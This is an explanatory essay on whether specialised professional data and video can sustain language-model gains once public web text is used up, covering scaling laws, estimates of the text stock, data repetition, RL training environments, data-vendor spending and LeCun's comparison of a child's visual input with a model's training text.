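# Specialised data and video as sources of gains once general text is used up

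## What it means for general text to run out

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of existing writing. Much of their improvement over the past several years has come from making them bigger and training them on more text, most of it from the public web. The web is finite, and training collections have grown far faster than people write new pages. At some point, then, general text (public, human-written text on every subject) will stop yielding further improvement, or at least cheap improvement.

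When general text runs out, the remaining sources people mention most often are specialised data and video. Specialised data comes from one field or kind of work, such as medicine, law, finance, program code, laboratory research or the internal records of firms. Some people think it contains much of the knowledge that models still lack. Others think video contains a great deal of information about the physical world that nobody writes down. Sceptics expect each source to help mainly with its own field or medium. They look for broad gains elsewhere, such as in text that models generate themselves or in practice on problems with checkable answers. Much of this disagreement depends on how scarce general text is and what would count as replacing it.

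### Tokens and the stages of training

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of less common ones. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so a 100,000-word book is about 125,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens would fill about eight million such books.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did follow more probable. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, since all of these help it predict the next token. Developers can use text in bulk because nobody has to label it, so a shortage of general text is mainly a problem for pretraining.

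Many developers now add mid-training, a stage that keeps the same prediction task but uses a smaller, more selective dataset, often heavy in mathematics or code. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, take this practice, along with aggressive filtering and repetition of the best material, as a sign that data rather than computing power is now the bottleneck. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a checker or judge scores its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A hospital or law firm can also take another organisation's finished base model and continue the prediction task on documents from its own field, which engineers call continued pretraining. Specialised data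 can enter at any of these stages, and a result from one stage may not hold at another.

### Why more text lowers a model's error

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by how far the loss falls. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over text it did not train on. A related measure, perplexity, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as the loss falls. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

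Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, smoothly enough that a formula fitted to small training runs can forecast a large one. Such formulas are scaling laws. The most widely used comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this:

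L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. A/N^a is the added loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a limited amount of it. A, B, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

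For Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla was indeed the better model. The lesson was that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run afterwards, so developers often train it on far more text than the rule prescribes, which uses up the stock of text faster. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter.

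Increasing the training data from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, close to one estimate of the usable stock of text, shrinks the data term B/D^b as follows.

| Training tokens | Published fit | Same fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

The extra columns are there because the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 of the original training runs by reading positions and colours off a published chart, then refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding the original exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped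 too early, as the original team confirmed. The published constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with Chinchilla itself, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The correction therefore changed the estimate of what further text is worth but not the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Even the corrected values should be treated with caution here, because the runs behind them stopped at 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times as many.

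Reducing loss by 0.02 to 0.05 lowers perplexity by only 2 to 5 percent, but the size of a drop in loss is a poor guide to how large the improvement will feel. The formula predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by just 0.06, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects. The relationship between loss and scores may be different for much stronger models, but this comparison is a reason not to dismiss the last few hundredths of loss.

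### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock of text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who rewrote the paper with new figures in 2024. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They distinguish three bodies of text, each larger than the last.

| Body of text | Estimate in tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
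| Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| The indexed web, which search engines cover | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| The whole web, closed platforms included | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web from Google's index, assuming about 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and one token per four bytes. Those central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their figure of 510 trillion is the median of simulations that let each input vary, and most of the wide interval around it comes from the page count, which could be anything from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. For the whole web, they used platform statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that to other years by the number of internet users,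 and added the years up. Much of the total is in social networks and messaging apps, where training would violate users' privacy and probably meet legal challenges.

The raw count needs to be lowered to exclude low-quality text and raised to account for repeated use. A lot of web text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues judged, from experiments in which models did best after heavy filtering, that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and the researchers counted this as multiplying the stock by three to five. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling it gives about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a web summary of the same work, also gives an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of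 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The forecast compares this stock of text with demand. Training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the largest known ones had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging a continuation of that trend with an estimate of how much text the expected computing power could absorb at 20 tokens per parameter. The median date for demand to reach the stock is 2028, with an 80 percent probability that it falls between 2026 and 2032. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027, and at a hundred times as many, demand would already have reached the stock in 2025.

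Epoch's *Will we run out of ML data?*, which announced the first version of this forecast in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The date has since moved several years later because assumptions about good text changed, not because more text was found. Epoch had first assumed that about half of all good text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Other groups then showed that carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They also showed that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised the estimate again. Because the forecast depends so much on what counts as good text, it should be treated as tentative.

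Later estimates are broadly similar. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, estimates a stock of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, with training sets growing 2.7-fold a year, and concludes that the largest training runs could use up public human text before 2030. Its short version, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, finds enough text to last until at least 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a much higher estimate, 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, but that figure includes images, video and audio converted into text equivalents. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

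Outsiders can't easily tell where developers stand within that range. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of computing power. If datasets grew 2.7-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 110 trillion in 2026 and nearly 300 trillion in 2027. Actual use of human text may well be lower, because developers have been moving computing power towards RL, which needs much less human text. *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth in human-written training data will slow for this reason.

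### What repeating text can and cannot do

Repetition accounts for a good part of the estimated stock, so it matters how many times text can usefully be repeated. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some on unrepeated data and some on smaller datasets repeated to the same total length. In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than an identical model trained on 178 billion different tokens. They concluded that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to four epochs, or passes through the dataset.

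After that its value decays. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the repeated set is worth as much as

U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k)))

fresh tokens, where the experiments put *k* at about 15. Four epochs then count for about 3.7 times U, and sixteen epochs for about 10.5 times U. No number of epochs gets past 16 times U. The 300-trillion figure already includes an allowance for this, so repetition cannot extend it a second time.

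Too much repetition makes a model worse, because it starts to fit the particular wording of its training text, an effect known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their most extreme runs but left it out of their formula, in which the benefit of repetition levels off but never reverses. Lovelace and colleagues account for it by adding a penalty to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeated passes multiplied by N/U, the number of parameters per different token, so larger models on smaller datasets suffer most. For 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, Muennighoff's formula gave a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Lovelace's gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached 17.7.

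These models were tiny by current standards, and the better one had more than four parameters for every unique token. A large general-purpose run has many tokens per parameter, so the penalty for repeating web text for a few epochs should be mild. The penalty is more serious for specialised data, because the whole written record of a field may be small. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports this reading with experiments on language models and a proof that, in a simple statistical model, the useful number of epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The penalty also depends on training technique. Lovelace and colleagues cut their overfitting coefficient by about 70 percent with strong weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training.

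Repetition cannot supply information that the text lacks. If no page in the collection describes how a certain surgical complication develops, a tenth pass through the collection will not teach a model how it develops.

### Three meanings of "exhausted"

Predictions that data will run out tend to blur together three situations, which would arrive at different times and call for different remedies.

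Developers are nowhere near having used every page on the web, which is one thing "running out" could mean. On the central estimate, 15 trillion tokens is about 3 percent of the indexed web, and 110 trillion would be a little over a fifth. No one would want to use every page, because so much of the remainder is spam, boilerplate or near-copies.

Running out could instead mean having used every good page. If 10 to 40 percent of the indexed web is worth keeping, that leaves 50 trillion to 200 trillion different tokens, and a training set of 110 trillion would fall within that range. The forecasts for 2026 to 2032 use this meaning and allow for repetition. But "good" has no independent definition. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if training on it gives better results at a similar size, so the stock of good text changes whenever somebody improves a filter.

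General text could also run out in the sense that more pages no longer help. In the scaling law this never happens, because B/D^b keeps shrinking without reaching zero, but each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. With the model's size held fixed, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens takes twenty times the computing power and lowers the loss by the 0.02 to 0.05 in the table above. Lower-quality pages may help even less. Villalobos and colleagues cite one pruning experiment in which most of a web dataset brought no benefit over repeating the best tenth. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI calculates that larger models can still deliver the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off, since the loss stays above E + B/D^b however large N becomes.

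The third situation matters most for specialised data and video, but the scaling law is of little use here. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) notes that even for ordinary text, the standard formula does not distinguish tokens processed from different tokens available, does not account for overfitting, and gives a loss that goes to infinity as data disappears, when it should stop at the level of a model that has learned nothing. The formula's constants are also specific to the mixture of text that produced them. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on program code and found a similar balance between parameters and tokens, but they used separate models trained and tested on code. D counts tokens without regard to subject. A million hospital records might barely change the loss on web text and yet teach a model a great deal of medicine, or they might improve its reasoning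 on matters far from medicine, and only tests of ability can distinguish these outcomes.

### Kinds of gain

Suppose a developer takes a finished model, continues its pretraining on medical text, and gives it the same six tests before and after. The scores here are invented and show the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam | 60 | 74 | In-field gain |
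| University biology | 64 | 68 | Transfer |
| Contract law | 57 | 57 | None |
| School mathematics | 70 | 70 | None |
| Programming | 55 | 51 | Forgetting |
| French translation | 72 | 66 | Forgetting |

The 14-point gain on the licensing exam is an in-field gain, an improvement on tasks from the field that the training data came from. The developer did not train on biology courses, so the 4-point gain in biology is transfer, though to a closely related field, since medical texts contain a lot of biology. Programming and translation got worse because of forgetting, in which new training alters parameters that old abilities depended on.

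A general gain would carry over to many unrelated kinds of task, so scores in law, mathematics, programming and translation would all rise too. That did not happen here, but the average of the six scores still rose from 63 to just over 64. A developer who published only that average could present a medical improvement as a general one. The same is true of exams like MMLU, which pool dozens of subjects, some of them medical.

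Comparing scores before and after the medical training can also mislead, because the second set comes from a model that has had more training, and extra training on almost anything might have raised the biology score somewhat. A better comparison is with a second copy of the original model that received an equal number of tokens of general text. If that copy also reached 68 in biology, the 4-point gain could not be attributed to the medical data in particular. If it stayed at 64, the gain would count as transfer from medicine. The same control can make a result look better. If the second copy also dropped to 51 in programming, that loss would be due to further training in general rather than to the medical text.

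## The case for specialised data

The case for specialised data can succeed even if each dataset improves a model only in its own field. If a developer collected data on accounting, then radiology, then contract law, and got a gain in each, those gains might eventually cover most paid work. Will DePue, an AI researcher, makes the fullest version of this argument in his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*. He reasons that models do well mainly where their training data is dense, and that most paid work barely appears in public data, so progress will depend on collecting the missing data deliberately. He wants a programme as ambitious as Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres.

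### Where models already do well

DePue sees the web as a huge, one-time supply of training data that people built up over decades without meaning to. He writes that where AI systems underperform, the relevant data is almost always scarce online, private, expensive or missing altogether. He expects that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had as much data for those fields as for code. He also credits focused data collection with much of the past year's visible progress, including OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity.

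But code and mathematics also differ from accounting in that a computer can often check the answer. RL works best with a reliable checker, so models might be good at code because programmers have published so much of it, because tests can score it automatically, or both. DePue's comparison cannot separate these explanations. His cybersecurity example has also dated quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, but if the results are right, a lead built on data may not last long.

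### Work that leaves no public record

The second step of the argument concerns undocumented procedures and the tacit knowledge that people use at work, which DePue calls "the dark matter of the internet". An insurance adjuster may know which repair estimates to distrust, for example, but no web page explains how to spot them. DePue accepts that researchers may find ways to learn from much less data, but he points out that even a very efficient learner cannot learn from data that does not exist.

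Much other data exists inside organisations. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that developers have trained, tested and deployed AI on less than 0.01% of all data. The rest, more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion trillion bytes), belongs to people, companies and governments, and doubles every two years. OpenMined's main example is health, where hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients each hold part of the record.

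The percentage is much less informative than it looks. At four bytes per token, 180 zettabytes would be about 150 million times the usable stock of public text, so nearly all of it must be something other than text. An hour of high-definition video can take up as many bytes as several thousand books. Some of the uses of private data that OpenMined describes also don't involve training. A model can give a better answer by looking up a firm's documents, but its parameters stay the same. The claim that organisations hold valuable unused data is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on the byte count.

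DePue would begin with a census of the data that developers have and lack. He would then predict what a model in 2030 will still do badly and work backwards to what developers should collect now. Some of this data would fill gaps in coverage, and some, such as harder mathematics problems and more legal drafts, would add volume in fields that developers already train on. His methods include licensing archives, buying whole companies for their data, running businesses at a loss to generate it, and persuading important firms to stop deleting their records. He also suggests legislation covering government-funded research. Owners and the law may not permit all of this.

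### Andrew Ho's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months as a researcher, to start a company that will sell RL datasets to the leading developers. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he believes that language models generalise poorly and perform unevenly even in programming, where developers have spent heavily. He thinks most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He does not expect scale alone to fix this, and he thinks developers will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years.

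Ho also writes that the missing data is hard to make because "most work is highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment." A company can record an expert doing a job well, which gives a model one "golden path" to imitate, but the recording doesn't show whether other choices would have worked. A recorded negotiation might show that the other side accepted an offer, but not whether it would have accepted a lower one. In an interview with Roytburg (2026), published as *‘I’m just stuck’*, Ho said that abilities have advanced fastest where results are easy to check. He thinks developers have already made the easy gains there, so the next ones must come from messier work that needs judgement.

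His first products will cover complex analyses in bioinformatics and everyday laboratory work, such as interpreting photographs of experiments. He says even GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at mid-year, succeeds at the bioinformatics analyses only about 30% of the time. That matches the results of a test he helped write at OpenAI, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which gave models 129 problems in genomics and neighbouring fields. Each problem had messy data files, a short description and a quantity to estimate, and the model had to choose the method. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 31.5% in the separate Pro mode. Models often noticed a fault in the data but then ignored it in their analysis. Ho calls the missing ability "research taste", and models would probably not gain it by learning more facts about genetics.

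Other results from the same test make it less clear that missing data is the main limit. The score rose from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra, in a table that gives Sol 32.3%. The company says Astra received "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't describe it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from specialised data. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores only in single digits at its lowest reasoning setting. The same model, with the same training data, scores several times higher when it works on a problem for longer, so it evidently had some of the necessary skill already.

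### What developers buy

Early data vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes the market's move since then towards professionals. Mercor, which began as a hiring platform, was among the first vendors to recruit highly skilled American workers. A developer that cannot buy a bank's files can still pay people who know how banking work is done. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the head of the data company Labelbox, describes the main trend as a shift from asking people which of two answers they prefer to "gyms", where models practise with automatic feedback.

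Developers now buy several kinds of specialised data, and each enters training differently.

| Kind of data | What the developer receives | Usual role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written problem | A question and a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain | RL, with a judge applying the rubric |
| Recorded work session | A person's actions, documents and decisions during a real task | Examples to imitate |
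| Simulated workplace | Working copies of software, with files, messages and a way to score results | RL on long tasks |
| Licensed archive | Existing documents or records | Pretraining or mid-training |

Rubrics make it possible to grade work that depends heavily on judgement. A rubric for a legal memo, for example, might give three points for spotting that a notice arrived late and two for citing the right statute. The quality of the score depends on both the criteria listed and the judge who applies them.

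Simulated workplaces, which engineers call RL environments, are more elaborate. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* defines one as a task, a grading rubric and a harness, the software through which the model acts. *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, a set of notes on the views of Surge AI's chief executive, describes a simulated start-up with message threads, support tickets and a codebase. When its cloud service fails, the model has to work out what to do. Chen wants graders to examine the model's steps as well as its result, since a model might reach the right answer after fifty random attempts.

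According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies had begun selling RL environments by January 2026, and some simply hire overseas developers to copy websites. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls for more ambitious environments that teach whole jobs, built by full-time specialists who spend months on the tasks and draw on experts' tacit knowledge. Mechanize builds such environments itself.

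Archives may lose value as models improve. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that much proprietary data is the product of labour, such as years of customer calls or surveys. Once AI can do that labour, a competitor can recreate the dataset cheaply. His point applies less to records that nobody can produce again, such as twenty years of patients' outcomes.

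### From an expert to a training signal

GeneBench-Pro is a test, and OpenAI keeps most of it private, but its problems have the same parts as an RL task. An invented problem of the same type could involve ancient DNA, which decays in a way that makes sequencing machines read some Cs as Ts. A careless analyst can mistake this damage for real genetic differences.

A geneticist writes a program that simulates the genomes of an ancient population with about 20% of its ancestry from a second group. The program adds realistic damage and swaps a few sample labels. The geneticist then writes a short prompt asking what share of the ancestry came from the second group, without mentioning either fault. Because the data is simulated, the geneticist knows exactly what went into it. Li and Ho set the accepted answer at what a correct analysis can recover from the files, which may differ slightly from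 the share set in the program. Suppose the accepted answer here is 0.20, and the grader allows anything from 0.18 to 0.22.

Next, the geneticist runs plausible but wrong analyses. Ignoring the damage might give 0.31, and missing the swapped labels might give 0.26. If a wrong method gave an answer within the accepted range, the task would reward mistakes and need redesigning. Trial runs with a model can expose leaked answers and shortcuts, and an outside specialist checks that the problem is realistic and has only one defensible answer. OpenAI sent 82 of its 129 problems to such reviewers. The reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours to solve a typical problem. At OpenAI's rate of $200 an hour, that comes to $4,000 to $8,000, excluding the cost of writing the problem.

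In RL, the model might attempt the finished task sixteen times. If five attempts pass, the average score is 5/16, or about 0.31. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, so it reinforces each success with a weight of 0.69 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.31. Simulation largely solves Ho's problem with golden paths, because the grader can score routes that no expert took. But it only works where somebody understands the subject well enough to simulate it.

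If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it some but not all of the time, and each better model makes some existing tasks obsolete. That helps explain why DePue thinks developers are running short of hard RL tasks, and why they keep buying them.

### What they spend

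DePue estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data vendors, not counting their own efforts, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year to reach that level.

News reports make the starting figure believable. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that Mercor took $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief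 executive, Brendan Foody, then claimed $3 billion in annualised gross revenue, which is the latest month's sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve.

Other vendors are growing too. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, originally a job site for graduates, has nearly $1 billion in annualised AI-training revenue. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report, puts Micro1's annualised gross revenue at $500 million, of which $150 million to $200 million is net.

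The forecast for 2030 is much less secure. DePue argues that because data and computing power matter equally, spending on them should become comparable. But important data can be cheap. The web mattered enormously and cost developers very little. Vendors can also sell one dataset to several customers, as Micro1 already does at gross margins of 80 to 90 percent. Such reselling could limit what each developer pays, and it would weaken DePue's claim that data gives its owner a lasting advantage. Ho's forecast also has some tension in it, because he expects the money to come from companies that he considers overvalued and chronically unprofitable. Vendors also depend on a handful of buyers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach.

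Many of the people making this case sell data. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, and his company, Mercor, supplies that knowledge. Ho, Mechanize and the heads of Surge and Labelbox have similar interests. OpenMined is a non-profit, but it builds networks for using private data. DePue's essay mentions no data business of his own, though it recommends investing in data companies. What buyers do is better evidence than what sellers forecast, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can measure whether a dataset helps before ordering more. Their purchases suggest that they find the gains within a dataset's own field worth paying for, but don't show whether they expect those gains to transfer to other fields, since they could buy the same data either way.

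### Buying skills one at a time

Critics see developers' purchases of specialised data as an admission that models generalise poorly. A person who has learned statistics in genetics can use much of it in economics, and if models generalised as well, developers would not need a separate dataset for each profession. Ho accepts that models generalise poorly and sells specialised data as a remedy. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher whose argument The Decoder summarises, thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised, improving at programming and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He argues that early models only seemed general because their training text covered so many subjects. He is only about 40% confident in this view.

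DePue replies that general intelligence may be unnecessary. Chess engines play well without it, though people once thought a machine would need it. He expects the same to happen in software, mathematics and most of the economy, with physical work about three years behind. The limit on automation is then how much of that work the data covers.

He also thinks the data that fills the last gaps in coverage will be worth the most. If a job has twenty steps and all of them must succeed, a system that is 95% reliable at each step completes the job only 36% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. A dataset that fixes one rare kind of error could therefore be worth far more than its effect on an average score would suggest. But rare errors tend to occur in the situations that are hardest to find and record.

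Chess supports only part of DePue's reply. It shows that a narrow system can master a task that people associate with intelligence. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, learned by playing against itself under fixed rules, without any human games to study. Most jobs have no such rules, and they keep producing cases that no dataset contains. Even with very wide coverage, DePue's position still requires a model to generalise from the cases it trained on to similar new ones, though not as far as his critics have in mind.

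## The case for video

The workplace data that DePue wants to collect is mostly knowledge that somebody could write down, given enough time and money. People also know a great deal that they would struggle to put into words, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, and a camera can record some of that. The case for video rests on two claims. The modest claim is that developers have hardly used video, so it can extend training when text runs short. The strong claim is that text describes the world only partly, so a model has to learn physics, space and cause by seeing them. These claims need separate evidence, because video could be plentiful and still teach a model little except how to handle more video.

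### A stock that developers have barely used

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models, makes a modest case for video. According to digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026), a machine-written summary of his interview on the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, he disputed the idea that the world is running out of training data and named video among the large untapped sources. In an earlier interview, from February 2025, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in full as *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean said, "We're training a little bit on video data," and added that this was nowhere close to all the visual input available. Google owns YouTube, so he is well placed to know, but developers may use much more video by now.

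Besides video, Dean expects gains from text that models generate and from better use of existing text. He told Patel that a large model could make 100 passes through the world's text with dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This would take a lot of computing power and far exceed the four passes that Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly as good as new text.

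He also sees a limit to what watching can teach. Infants learn about gravity by picking things up and dropping them, he said, and gravity is much harder to learn about from events they didn't cause. He would prefer a model that acts and observes the results to one that passively observes a giant dataset.

### What text leaves out

In the introduction to *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) write that good text is finite and nearly exhausted, while the visual world offers an endless signal. They also call text "a lossy compression of reality". Lossy compression makes a file smaller by permanently discarding detail, as a JPEG does with a photograph. They liken language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who can describe the shadows on the wall but have never seen the objects that cast them.

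For example, most readers of the sentence "She left the glass at the edge of the table, and the cat jumped up" expect the glass to fall. The sentence doesn't mention the glass's weight, how far it stuck out or how hard the cat landed, because the writer could rely on readers having seen similar things happen. A video would show the overhang, the impact and the way the glass tips.

Yann LeCun, a co-author of that paper, is the best-known defender of the strong claim. He spent 12 years at Meta, first as head of its AI research lab and later as chief AI scientist, then left to found AMI. The company builds world models, which predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action. It has raised a reported $1 billion, so he has a large stake in being right. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he argued that language carries too little information to build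 such a model. He said that people can imagine a water bottle turned through 90 degrees without using words, and that nobody could describe standing up from a chair in enough detail to control the muscles.

LeCun supports this with examples of what machines still can't do. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can load a dishwasher, while models that pass the bar exam can do neither. A lack of visual experience may explain this, but so may clumsy robot hands, the very high reliability that driving demands, and a lack of data on actions, which ordinary video doesn't record either. These physical examples have held up better than some of his claims about the limits of text. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a Harvard lecture, listed mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things that language models are not good for,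 and they have since become good at both.

Video also leaves out information. It doesn't show how heavy a closed box is until somebody lifts it, and it rarely shows why people act as they do. Text often gives reasons, measurements and general laws. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine bases an objection to the case for video on the fact that text records human thinking.

### A four-year-old and a language model

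LeCun's most quoted argument compares what a small child has seen with what a language model has read. He has changed the figures several times. The version here comes from slides for a talk in September 2025, in which LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, sets out each step. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries one byte per second:

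16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte = 115 trillion bytes

For the language model he assumes 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each:

30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes

On these figures the child has taken in about 1.3 times as much data as the model. In the 2024 slides, LeCun put the child ahead by a factor of 50, assuming ten bytes per second for each fibre and a model trained on only 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. Most of the child's lead came from the assumed rate, which he later cut to one byte per second. He has also used a rate of about one megabyte per second for the whole optic nerve, in remarks quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. Other estimates run from 1 to 10 megabits per second, or 0.125 to 1.25 megabytes.

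| Assumed rate, both eyes together | Child's total after four years | Compared with 20 trillion bytes of text (2024) | Compared with 90 trillion bytes of text (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second | 1,150 trillion bytes | 58 times | 13 times |
| 2 megabytes per second | 115 trillion bytes | 5.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 megabyte per second | 58 trillion bytes | 2.9 times | 0.6 times |
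| 0.125 megabytes per second | 7 trillion bytes | 0.4 times | 0.1 times |

The estimate for text is just as sensitive to its assumptions. At four bytes per token, the figure that Villalobos and colleagues use for web text, 30 trillion tokens come to 120 trillion bytes, slightly more than the child has seen. If past growth continued, the largest datasets would reach roughly 110 trillion tokens in 2026. Even at three bytes per token, that is almost three times as much data as the child has seen. LeCun's latest statement of the argument is more cautious. At the RAISE Summit in Paris, he put both totals at around 100 trillion bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, which makes them about equal despite the article's headline.

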